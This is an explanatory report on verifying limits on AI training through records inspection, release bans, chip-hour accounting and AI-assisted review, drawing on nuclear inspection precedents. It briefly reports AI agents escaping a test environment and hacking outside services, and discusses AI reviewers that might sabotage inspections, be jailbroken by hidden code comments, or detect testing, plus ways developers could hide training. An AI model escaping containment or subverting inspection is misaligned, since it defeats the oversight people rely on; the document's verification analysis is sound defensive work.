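# Document inspection and release bans as ways to verify limits on AI training

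## What inspectors must establish when AI training is limited

Laws, treaties and agreements between companies can limit AI training, the computation that creates an AI model or changes an existing one. Anyone who accepts such a limit needs to know that the others are keeping to it. Verification means gathering enough evidence to justify confidence that they are. Much of the research on verifying training limits is about hardware, such as meters and restrictions on chips and cables. Document inspection and release bans need no new hardware. In document inspection, inspectors from outside a developer read its internal records, including messages, code, accounts, and logs of the jobs its computers ran. A release ban forbids developers to make any new model available to outsiders while the training limit lasts.

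### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its training. In July, its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that it did. The announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's "latest models intended for deployment". Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on the day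 of the announcement. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued throughout, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

All of this relies on OpenAI's own account. The announcement gives the length of the pause but no start date, as TechSpot noted at the time. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a lab is sincere about pausing.

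An outsider trying to confirm the pause would first have had trouble with its wording. A model that OpenAI meant only for its own researchers was arguably not "intended for deployment", so training it would not have broken the promise. The outsider would have needed a list of the models covered, the dates, and a rule for telling a small run from a large one. They would then have needed records of which jobs ran on which machines during those two weeks, and some assurance that the records covered all the machines.

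Electricity use would not have shown whether the pause was being followed, because a data centre could have drawn as much power during the pause as before it. The same machines could have been running evaluations or permitted jobs, and the new safety monitoring also used computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitored. OpenAI said that some research workloads had resumed under stronger controls while others remained paused, so an inspector who visited twice might have found different jobs running each time without any breach of the pause.

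### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. They measure it in chip-hours or in total arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days supply 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule might limit compute in either unit.

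A model consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, while inference (running a finished model to produce outputs) leaves them unchanged. Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) bases its analysis on the different loads that training and inference put on a data centre. During training, many chips work on one model and constantly send each other large sets of corrections to the weights, whereas during inference, copies of a model work more or less separately and exchange only text. A government might therefore restrict traffic between machines in the hope of slowing training without customers noticing.

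Reinforcement learning weakens that hope, because much of it is inference. The model generates attempts at a task, which are scored before the developer computes new weights. Clymer's example is a developer that keeps 95% of its compute under inspection and hides 5%. The inspected machines generate the attempts, which looks like ordinary inference, and the hidden machines calculate the updates. He thought training might continue this way at close to its former efficiency, though the developer would still have to smuggle the attempts out and the updated models back in.

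Regulators have settled on chips as their usual means of controlling AI. Advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, which are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power, whereas code fits on a portable drive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) observed that governments and companies had already begun to use compute to govern AI. US export controls on high-end chips are one example. Focusing on chips also lets regulators leave small users alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not been peer reviewed, covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

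### Four claims that a verifier may need to test

"We have stopped training" bundles several claims together, and evidence for one may be worthless for another. Baker and colleagues separate the uses of compute that a developer has declared, meaning reported to the inspectors, from the uses it has not. They then divide undeclared uses between data centres that inspectors know about and data centres that they do not. With one addition, their scheme gives four claims:

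1. Declared chips do the work that the developer says they do.
2. The developer's account covers all the chips it has declared.
3. The developer has no undeclared data centres.
4. Nobody at the developer is carrying out prohibited research.

The rule determines what an honest account of declared work would contain. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests some possible claims: that certain compute is used only for inference, that the model running on it is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. An inspector can check each claim against a log or a sample of outputs. In OpenAI's case, the equivalent claim would have been that the runs still going in August were the smaller ones.

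Inspectors must establish that a developer's records cover all the computing at a site. A developer could describe nine clusters accurately and omit a tenth in the same building. To detect this, an inspector compares the chip-hours in the logs with the chip-hours the site could have supplied, and asks the developer to explain the difference. Some difference will always remain because chips break down and stand idle, so a developer could hide prohibited training within whatever margin the inspector tolerates.

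Undeclared data centres are a harder problem, because a developer can describe its known sites accurately and completely and still train elsewhere. Baker and colleagues include large collections of chips scattered over many places in this category. Clymer puts the median error of past intelligence estimates of concealed military assets, such as tanks and warheads, at about 15%. He expects compute to be easier to count than missiles, but doubts that outsiders could tell whether the Chinese government had diverted 5% of the country's compute to secret sites.

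Clymer also estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in late 2025. Five per cent of that is 150,000 chips, fifteen times the number in the 90-day run above. They would finish that run in six days if the work divided perfectly among them, which it never quite does.

Baker and colleagues' scheme deliberately leaves small-scale activity alone, so the claim about research is an addition to it. That claim matters where an agreement also restricts work on better training methods, since a better method gets more from the same chips. Such work may never need a large training run. Clymer describes a developer that trains thousands of small models in parallel, each on a single rack of about 100 chips, and passes only experimental results between racks. Counting chips or limiting traffic might reveal little about this work. The researchers'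 messages, code changes and queued experiments would reveal much more, so the case for reading documents is strongest for this claim.

A developer that passed on all four counts might still be doing something dangerous. Baker and colleagues note that proving a training run stayed under a limit on operations does not prove that the limit was well chosen.

### Evidence, prevention and deterrence

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run in a job log has evidence of a breach, but by then the run may be over and the new model saved. Log inspection may therefore come too late to prevent a breach. It can still deter one if the developer, though able to break the rule, expects to lose by doing so.

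Document inspection mainly supplies evidence. Even a developer's refusal to open its files can serve as evidence if the agreement treats refusal as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation works on a similar presumption. A release ban works mainly by prevention and deterrence. It prevents release directly but affects training only indirectly, because a developer that cannot sell a new model has less reason to pay for one.

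A simple inequality shows how the two fit together. Let *G* be what a developer expects to gain from secret training, *p* the probability that inspectors catch it, and *L* what it loses if they do. If the developer keeps the gain either way, and cares only about the expected result, cheating fails to pay when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Inspecting documents raises the chance of catching a developer that cheats (*p*), while banning releases lowers what the developer gains by cheating (*G*). If, for illustration, cheating gained a developer $1 billion and the penalty were $4 billion, inspectors would need a better than 25% chance of catching it to make cheating unprofitable. If a release ban halved the gain, they would need a better than 12.5% chance. How much a ban reduces the gain is open to dispute, because a developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

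Clymer's post deals with hardware methods, from unplugging the fast cables between server racks to recomputing a sample of outputs. A commenter suggested two further routines, "looking over shoulders at internal documents, and banning new releases". Clymer replied that both were valid. He said he had been looking for mechanisms that hardware enforces and that require no trust in any hardware already in place, which he considered the right standard for international agreements. In their brief exchange, neither writer discussed how well document inspection or release bans would work.

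Verification proposals often omit document inspection and release bans. Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Neither inspecting the developer's records nor banning releases is a separate layer, although the last three layers, which depend on people, resemble document inspection. Baker and colleagues think states could set up these three soonest. They think it will probably remain possible to get around the technical layers until research on them has made substantial progress.

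### Three settings

Clymer's reply limits his standard to international agreements. This matters because how much an inspector has to prove depends on who is checking whom. Forlini reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was time to build tools for coordinating this kind of slowdown "across labs and across countries". Coordinating labs is a different problem from coordinating countries, and both differ from the problem a government faces when dealing with a company on its own territory.

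When a regulator inspects a domestic company, a legislature can require the company to hand over records and can punish it for lying. The US government was already pressuring developers over releases in mid-2026. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic had withdrawn two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and that Meta faced pressure to submit its models for review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that such an arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". So a government can hold up a release without installing anything in a data centre. The order as reported did not cover training, so the episode provides no evidence about it.

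**Rival companies.** Competitors have no such power over each other. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a problem in game theory in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. eWeek, citing The Verge, quotes Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, as saying that OpenAI risks being "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down and the others do not. According to Fortune (2026), the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Neutrality also matters because the records that would prove a pause are full of trade secrets, and no company will show them to a competitor's engineers.

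Rival states may have no court that both accept, and a government can help its own companies cheat. A state that limits its AI training while its rival does not may also end up at a strategic disadvantage. Baker and colleagues therefore look for verification methods that work even against a state determined to conceal a violation.

Arms control offers precedents for stationing inspectors on site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. They could check at the gate because a missile had to pass through it, but a trained model is a file and may be useful without ever leaving the building.

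Writers on verification disagree sharply about whether people can do for AI what they did at Votkinsk. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states need not wait for tools that can withstand a hostile government. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the AI companies with access to nearly everything, which it calls whole-lab inspection. Clymer wanted no trust placed in existing hardware, and estimated that his stricter methods would take about a year to prepare. Delay may also carry risks. *The Closing Window* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines which events could leave governments less able to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to.

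## Inspecting internal documents: what is read and how it is checked

Training a large model involves many people, and most of them leave written records. A researcher proposes an experiment and discusses it with colleagues. An engineer writes the code and stores it in a repository, which keeps every earlier version and the name of whoever changed it. The engineer then submits the job to a scheduler, which queues jobs and assigns machines to them. While the job runs, monitoring software collects telemetry (readings of how hard each chip is working and how much data passes between machines), and an experiment tracker saves the settings and results. In other departments, buyers order chips, accountants pay for electricity and managers decide whether the finished model can go on sale.

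These records are useful to an inspector mainly because different people and machines produce them for different reasons. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would have to make all of them agree. Each kind of record answers some questions about a training limit and leaves others open:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Who started each job, on which machines and for how long | Whether the job's label is honest |
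| Compute telemetry | How hard the chips worked and how much data they exchanged | What the work was for |
| Code repositories | Which training methods staff wrote, and when they changed them | Whether this is the code that actually ran |
| Experiment trackers | The settings and results of each trial, including failures | Trials that researchers ran without the tracker |
| Staff messages | Purposes, instructions and workarounds | Anything staff said aloud or on private devices |
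| Research plans | What the developer approved before work began | What researchers did afterwards |
| Chip purchases | How many chips the developer bought | Where the chips are now |
| Power bills | How much electricity a site used in total | What the machines did with it |
| Release approvals | Which models came up for release and who cleared them | Models that the developer keeps for itself |

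### How much weight each record can bear

How far an inspector can trust a record depends partly on who keeps it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) considered compute providers, the companies that rent out data-centre capacity. They judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter a provider's billing records, which list the hardware requested and the hours of use. Customers can disguise a job's telemetry by changing how the job runs, though this would probably slow it down. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code, data or settings.

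These judgements hold when the developer and the provider are different companies. A developer that runs its own data centres keeps its own usage records, and no provider has a second copy. In that case, inspectors would rely more on records also held by outsiders, notably chip sellers and electricity companies.

An auditor can follow a chip from factory to data centre by matching the invoice with the carrier's tracking data, the shipping documents and the warehouse's receiving report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such paperwork checks as low in effectiveness and on-site inspection as high. US export filings add up everything shipped to a buyer, so they do not show what is in a building today. Inspectors would therefore visit the site, compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the developer's inventory, and switch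 the machines on, because a dummy chip can carry a genuine label.

A power bill is a cruder check. As an illustration, 100,000 chips that each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including their share of cooling and networking, would use about 100 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. A much larger bill would suggest machines missing from the inventory, but it would not show that anyone had trained a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, did distinguish training from inference in simulated data centres by the rhythm of a site's power use. Their method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so it could not work from a monthly bill, which gives only one total.

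Staff messages are harder to interpret than meter readings, but they can show what people meant to do. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort audit evidence into four classes: structural (organisation charts and board minutes), procedural (written procedures and system documentation), operational (including interviews, incident records and working communications) and technical (including logs, code and model weights). They argue that only operational evidence reveals when staff depart from written procedures, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual practice found that people systematically failed to follow existing procedures. Under a training limit, a company policy against large runs would show what the company had told its staff to do, while a message asking a colleague to log a training run as an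 evaluation would show that someone was evading the policy.

Release approvals also make it possible to check whether the model in use is the one that passed safety tests. Software can compute a short fingerprint from a model's file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the two models' fingerprints. Inspectors could then ask which logged job produced the file. If no permitted job did, someone trained the model on machines, or during hours, that the logs do not cover.

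### From declaration to finding

An inspection starts with the developer declaring its sites, chips and planned jobs. Avellar and Grunewald would have a company hand over an inventory with serial numbers, a map of its server racks, and its shipping and receiving logs before a visit, so that inspectors know what they should find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests periodic statements of compliance, signed by at least five employees from different divisions. He expects these to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They do make it harder for a company to blame a single employee's misunderstanding later.

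The developer must then stop deleting records. Companies routinely erase old logs to save space or protect customers' privacy, and the sample audit finding in Gomez and colleagues' paper describes a company that deleted key data under its ordinary retention rules before investigators could see it. An agreement could set a minimum period for keeping records. It could also require the cryptographically signed ledger of code that Scher describes. The developer would keep the code but regularly submit fingerprints of it. Inspectors could then detect any later edit, but they could not tell from the ledger whether an entry was false when the developer made it.

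Inspectors next receive read-only accounts, which let them search records but not change them or start jobs. Gomez and colleagues divide this access into tiers. Generalist auditors read policies, personnel files and accounts through the company's ordinary systems. Technical specialists examine model weights and security logs in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network connection and no way to copy text or attach a drive. The clean room records everything the specialists open, which helps the company detect theft of its secrets and lets others see how much the specialists examined.

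Once inspectors have access, they compare totals from different sources to see whether they agree. They also sample individual jobs and read everything about each one, including its code, its settings and the messages that mention it. If they find a discrepancy, they ask the developer to explain it and provide further logs, since a discrepancy alone does not prove a violation. If the answers do not satisfy them, they interview staff or examine the machines.

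The inspection ends in a written finding. In Gomez and colleagues' example, the finding states the problem, rates its severity, explains its likely effects and names the person who must fix it. Inspectors checking a training limit would also need to say how much they had been able to see, because a report of no breach is much weaker evidence from someone who read only policies than from someone who read the job logs. Auditors distinguish "reasonable assurance", for which they need sufficient evidence, from "limited assurance", which some standards let them give when their access or testing was restricted.

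A conventional audit may be too slow for a short pause. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, while OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. Inspectors could have confirmed that pause afterwards from preserved records, or followed it as it happened through continuous auditing, in which software constantly collects and tests records. Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing the least mature of the methods they compare.

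### Accounting for the chip-hours

Reconciliation is easiest to follow with numbers, all of them illustrative. Suppose a developer declares a site with 100,000 chips and the inspectors examine 30 days of records. The chips could have supplied

100,000 × 30 × 24 = 72 million chip-hours.

The inspectors add up the jobs in the scheduler's logs and find that they explain 93% of this total. The other 7%, about 5 million chip-hours, is missing. To see what a developer could have done with it, suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and that training achieves 40% of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The missing time is then worth

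5.04 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Three such months add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what outside analysts estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. An inspector who accepted a 7% gap as normal would therefore leave room for a GPT-4-sized run every quarter. Training methods have improved since GPT-4, so the same compute would now produce a better model.

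The inspectors can shrink the gap with telemetry. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate of compute, which multiplies the available hardware by the time, from an empirical one, which uses measurements such as counters inside chips that record how many instructions have run. In the example, the counters might show that chips were idle or broken for 4 million of the missing chip-hours, leaving only about 1 million, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to explain.

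Inspectors also need to carry the unexplained amount forward from month to month and add it up across sites. Heim and colleagues warn that a customer could train one model in stages, using several providers or accounts, so that no single provider sees enough compute to report. They recommend tracking the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total. Records of data entering and leaving a site also help, since they can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in a job. Inspectors might use them to catch a developer that splits training between inspected and hidden machines, as in Clymer's example, if they could tell the training traffic from ordinary business traffic.

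Government officials have little experience with audits of this kind. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the capacity that cloud companies supply to each customer to enforce export controls. They rate the proposal's likely effectiveness as medium, and they class it as novel because export-control officials do not currently use it.

The sum also cannot show whether the developer declared all its chips or labeled its jobs correctly. If the developer left out any chips, the figure of 72 million is wrong. The 93% of hours counted as explained includes every job with a label in the log, so it would include a forbidden training run logged as an evaluation. Inspectors have to open individual jobs to find such a run.

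### Sampling the jobs

Suppose a fraction *f* of a developer's jobs breaks the rule, and inspectors pick *n* jobs at random. Each pick misses the forbidden jobs with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If one job in 1,000 is forbidden, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, and 300 checks give a 26% chance. These figures assume that an inspector who opens a forbidden job always recognises it. If inspectors recognised half of them, they would need about 6,000 checks for the same 95% chance.

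Picking jobs at random works well when many small jobs may break the rule, but poorly for finding one big training run. If only one of a million jobs broke the rule, 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. Inspectors could instead pick chip-hours at random and examine the jobs that used them. If the forbidden run took up 1% of the logged chip-hours, about 300 picks would have a 95% chance of finding it.

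A developer might respond by splitting the run into many small jobs. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, where customers break a large payment into smaller ones to avoid automatic reports. Inspectors would have to group jobs that belong together before sampling them, for example by finding jobs that share code or load a model file that an earlier job saved.

### Rules that chip measurements cannot express

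Chip measurements suit rules about quantities, such as a maximum number of operations. They can also help distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues cite software that sorted AI jobs on a research supercomputer by type of model with 95% accuracy, using telemetry alone. They doubt it would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary more. They also note that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

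Even a perfect classifier would not show why someone ran a job. Two small training runs might use the same chips, power and network traffic, although one tests a way to make models safer and the other a way to train them more efficiently. An agreement that permits the first and forbids the second needs inspectors who can read the code and the research plan. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote his paper about such rules. He starts from an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, and asks how governments could check a ban on research without settling exactly which research to ban.

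Accounting for chip-hours does not solve Scher's problem because new training methods can take very little compute to develop. He cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models. About half of these methods took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. The unexplained compute in the worked example above is about 7,000 times that amount. Scher adds that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve the most advanced models eventually need more compute, which makes their work easier to detect.

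Some other possible rules also depend on documents. AI Frontiers suggests limiting how long AI agents may work without supervision, and barring them from starting training runs or authorising releases. Inspectors would check these limits in the agents' logs and permission settings. It also suggests restricting what developers may train a model to do in post-training, the stages that follow its initial training. An agreement might allow them to train a model to resist misuse but forbid them to improve its coding. To enforce this, inspectors would read the training datasets and compare the model's test scores before and after post-training. Verifying OpenAI's August pause would also have required documents, since no chip measurement shows whether a model is "intended for deployment".

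Scher proposes that organisations likely to do forbidden research should register their plans with the inspectors before starting. Hospitals similarly submit studies of human subjects to ethics boards, though Scher thinks software could make decisions much faster. Registration would mainly stop researchers from breaking the rules by accident. It would also weaken excuses, because unregistered work would break the registration rule whatever it was about. Reviewers would still find it hard to judge the plans, since nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead.

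Scher also proposes a check for training methods developed in secret. A group might develop a better method on a small secret cluster, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. Under the agreement Scher assumes, inspectors monitor nearly all large clusters. Developers would submit the code for training on monitored clusters, and reviewers would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to advanced AI. Scher counts this among the most valuable mechanisms in his catalogue, but it offers no protection if the group's secret data centre is also big enough for the final training run.

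### How close inspectors get to the work

Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms, 12 of them for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. He lists these 12 in rough order of priority, based on an informal weighing of costs and benefits. Disclosure on request, the least intrusive of the record-based mechanisms, is tenth. The developer keeps auditable records of its meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and gives inspectors the ones they ask for. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to a facility's records. Scher expects companies to accept disclosure on request more readily than permanent inspectors, but considers the evidence weaker because inspectors have to know what to ask for and the company chooses what to record.

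He places full-time resident auditors second. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, where they watch daily operations. An auditor who sits in an AI company's planning meetings would hear about a training run before it began and would know which logs should exist afterwards. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates in-house auditors as medium in readiness, meaning they would still take significant effort to put in place.

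The third item on Scher's list is monitoring software on employees' work devices. Many companies already run programs that log activity or block staff from sending files outside. Outside inspectors would also oversee these programs, perhaps with automated analysis so that no person reads most of the collected data. Scher warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression or general surveillance.

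AI Frontiers proposes whole-lab inspection, which combines all of this access. Inspectors would have read-only access to a company's communications, work logs, code and telemetry. They would also work alongside staff on site, question employees and examine hardware by hand. AI Frontiers compares the inspectors' view to that of a chief information security officer, the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems, but without the power to operate anything. To check that no large project exists elsewhere, governments would obtain production and sales records from the leading chip makers and compare them with the chips at declared sites.

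AI Frontiers expects this to be easy for companies to set up because much of the monitoring already exists. It asserts that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, but cites no source. Its claim that companies save logs of their experiments and computing jobs is more plausible, since they need these logs to manage their work. If screen recording is rare, inspectors would have to ask companies to install it, which would slow the agreement.

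The AI Frontiers article calls the detection of forbidden training runs "largely trivial" for inspectors inside a company, and likens hiding one to getting a plane off a runway unnoticed by air-traffic control. The comparison makes detection sound too easy, because a plane on a runway is visible, while a forbidden job in a scheduler looks like thousands of permitted ones until somebody reads its code. The article also reports no trial of the method. Scher says he is still uncertain how easily countries could verify restrictions on research. For declared organisations, he expects automated review to work best, with people reading only what the software flags.

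### Using AI systems to read the records

The argument for automating inspection is the volume of material to review. If an inspector needed 20 minutes for each of the 3,000 sampled jobs, the sample would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Reading messages and research plans would take more time. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents, either the company's own or outside ones they trust, to search company data for possible violations. Avellar and Grunewald would use language models for the simpler task of checking export documents.

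Scher puts AI-assisted code review at the top of his list for declared organisations. An AI system would screen all the code a company uses in its research and products, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents. To protect some of the developer's secrets, the system might report only what bears on the agreement, for example that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm, without showing inspectors how the algorithm works. Programmers already use AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot to look for bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks their makers could adapt some of these tools to look for violations.

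AI review would become more important if AI agents took over much of the research, as Scher expects. Colleagues might then exchange fewer messages about an experiment, but the agents' instructions, actions and outputs would form a detailed record. Scher proposes using software to search these records for forbidden research. He notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

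Even an accurate reviewer would produce many false alarms, because violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 documents in a million are evidence of a breach, and that the reviewer flags 90 of them along with 1% of the innocent documents. Inspectors would receive about 10,000 flagged documents, of which fewer than 1% were evidence of a breach, so they could not treat a flag as proof. They would still have only a hundredth of the original documents to read, and could reduce that further by starting with documents connected to large or unexplained jobs.

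Inspectors also need grounds for trusting the system, and Scher identifies two difficulties. First, an outsider has to confirm that the review happens every time it should and covers the complete set of records. Second, the system has to do the job well, so it must be skilled enough to understand new research and must not be inclined to sabotage the inspection. It must also resist jailbreaking, in which someone uses specially written text to make a model ignore its instructions. An engineer could hide such text in a code comment.

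A company's own AI agents could inspect its documents, since they already have access to its files, but the company trained them and has an interest in what they report. An outside AI system avoids that conflict of interest, but the company would have to let it read its most valuable secrets.

If a second AI system checks the reviewer, the same questions apply to the second system. Gomez and colleagues call this an "infinite regress" in their discussion of continuous auditing, because the auditing tools need auditing themselves. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated automated auditors as low in readiness, their category for technology without working prototypes. Scher, a co-author of that assessment, gave AI-assisted code review top priority a year later, but he based this on its costs and benefits. He reports no measured error rate for such a system.

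Inspectors could test the system by planting violations among the records and counting how many it finds. By the same sampling formula, if it caught all of 300 planted violations, inspectors could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. They would learn little about kinds of violation that nobody had thought to plant. The result would also mean less if the system could detect that it was being tested, and Scher notes that the field still lacks evaluation methods that remain reliable with models that can do this.

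## False, missing and hidden records

Inspectors who reconcile totals and sample jobs start from records that the developer hands over, and those records can be inaccurate or incomplete in three ways. A record may be false, as when an engineer logs a training run as an evaluation. A record may be missing because somebody destroyed it or because nobody made one, as when two managers agree on a run without writing it down or a technician starts it by hand without using the scheduler. Records may also be hidden, as when a whole operation has its own staff, machines and carefully kept logs in a building that the inspectors do not know about.

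### Why random sampling is not enough

In the sampling example above, one job in 1,000 broke the rule, and 3,000 random checks had a 95% chance of finding a forbidden job if inspectors recognised every one they opened. If the developer falsified its records so well that inspectors recognised only one forbidden job in a hundred, the chance would fall to 3%. If the forbidden run left no records, or the developer kept them in another building, inspectors would not find the run however many records they opened.

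Inspectors can catch more false records by comparing each one with evidence that its author did not control. They can also ask whether the stated activity makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Reading the available records more closely does not reveal missing or hidden ones, so inspectors have to learn of those in other ways, such as from a total that does not add up, a supplier's sales list or a person who knows about them.

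It is harder to prove that records are complete than that they are accurate. To test accuracy, an inspector picks an entry in the log and looks for the job it describes. To test completeness, the inspector has to start from the machines and check them against the log, which is possible only for machines that somebody has found. Finding one unlisted machine proves that a list is incomplete, but an inspector who finds none still can't rule out that one exists.

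Past AI training is harder to verify than past uranium enrichment. Uranium that enters an enrichment plant has to leave as product or waste, or stay in the equipment, and inspectors can measure the waste years later. Computing leaves no such residue, so a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that stood idle, unless something recorded its use at the time.

### Weapons records in South Africa, North Korea and Iraq

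South Africa is the most encouraging precedent. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and in September it signed an agreement opening its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Four days later, the agency's member states passed a resolution on verifying that the country's declared inventory was complete. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by three officials from the agency's safeguards department, describes the work. Waldo Stumpf of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation called it a "completeness investigation" in a talk at a conference in Italy in autumn 1995 (Stumpf, 1995).

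South Africa gave the inspectors a declaration of its nuclear material, its old operating records and access to its closed plants. The inspectors compared the operating records with the accounting records from the same period and determined the type and quantity of the nuclear material. Von Baeckmann and colleagues report that checking the declaration's accuracy took several months and depended on extensive cooperation from the South African authorities.

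In March 1993, sixteen months after the first inspection, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team and widened the investigation to the former weapons programme. South Africa invited the agency to visit every site connected with the programme, as *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) recounts. In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found nothing to suggest that the inventory was incomplete.

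The inspectors could not tell from the uranium accounts alone what the uranium was for. Some of the records that would have explained its purpose were reportedly gone. A briefing from the time of the visits, archived as *South Africa* (2023), says South Africa reported destroying its weapons components along with the drawings and software. Inspectors could measure the remaining uranium, but they had no such way to confirm that nobody had kept a copy of a drawing. It would be similarly hard to confirm that nobody had kept a copy of a trained model.

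North Korea also handed over records, but it cooperated less. On 8 May 2008 it gave an American delegation about 18,000 pages on its reactor and fuel-reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, where it had made plutonium for weapons, according to the State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008). The pages included daily operating logs, production notes and receipts. Analysts can use a reactor's operating history to calculate how much plutonium its fuel should contain. The Arms Control Association expected the Americans to compare the result with their own intelligence estimate, which they had reportedly just raised.

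Sung Kim, the diplomat who collected the pages, said they appeared to be a complete set, The Washington Times (2008) reported six days after the handover. Experts still needed at least several weeks to translate and review them. At that stage Kim could judge whether the logs had gaps in their dates, but not whether the entries were true. Northwest Asian Weekly's *North Korea hints at transparency — then takes it away* (2008) reports that within months North Korea had withdrawn its offer to inspectors and said it would restart reprocessing. Inspectors never obtained the reactor samples that would have let them check the logs against physical evidence.

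Even complete and accurate logs from the Yongbyon reactor would have covered only plutonium. A country can also make a bomb from enriched uranium, and in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a new enrichment plant at the same site. The reactor's records could not have ruled out uranium enrichment, just as a developer's logs cannot rule out an undeclared cluster.

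Iraq tried to deceive weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council had ordered it to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA checked the nuclear declarations, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest. Iraq submitted a series of declarations that left out large parts of its programmes. In September 1991, inspectors making a surprise visit to offices in Baghdad found documents describing a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had denied. Iraqi guards then held the inspectors in a car park for four days to stop them leaving with the documents.

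UNSCOM made progress in investigating Iraq's biological weapons programme by going to the country's suppliers. Their sales records showed that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it still denied putting them into weapons.

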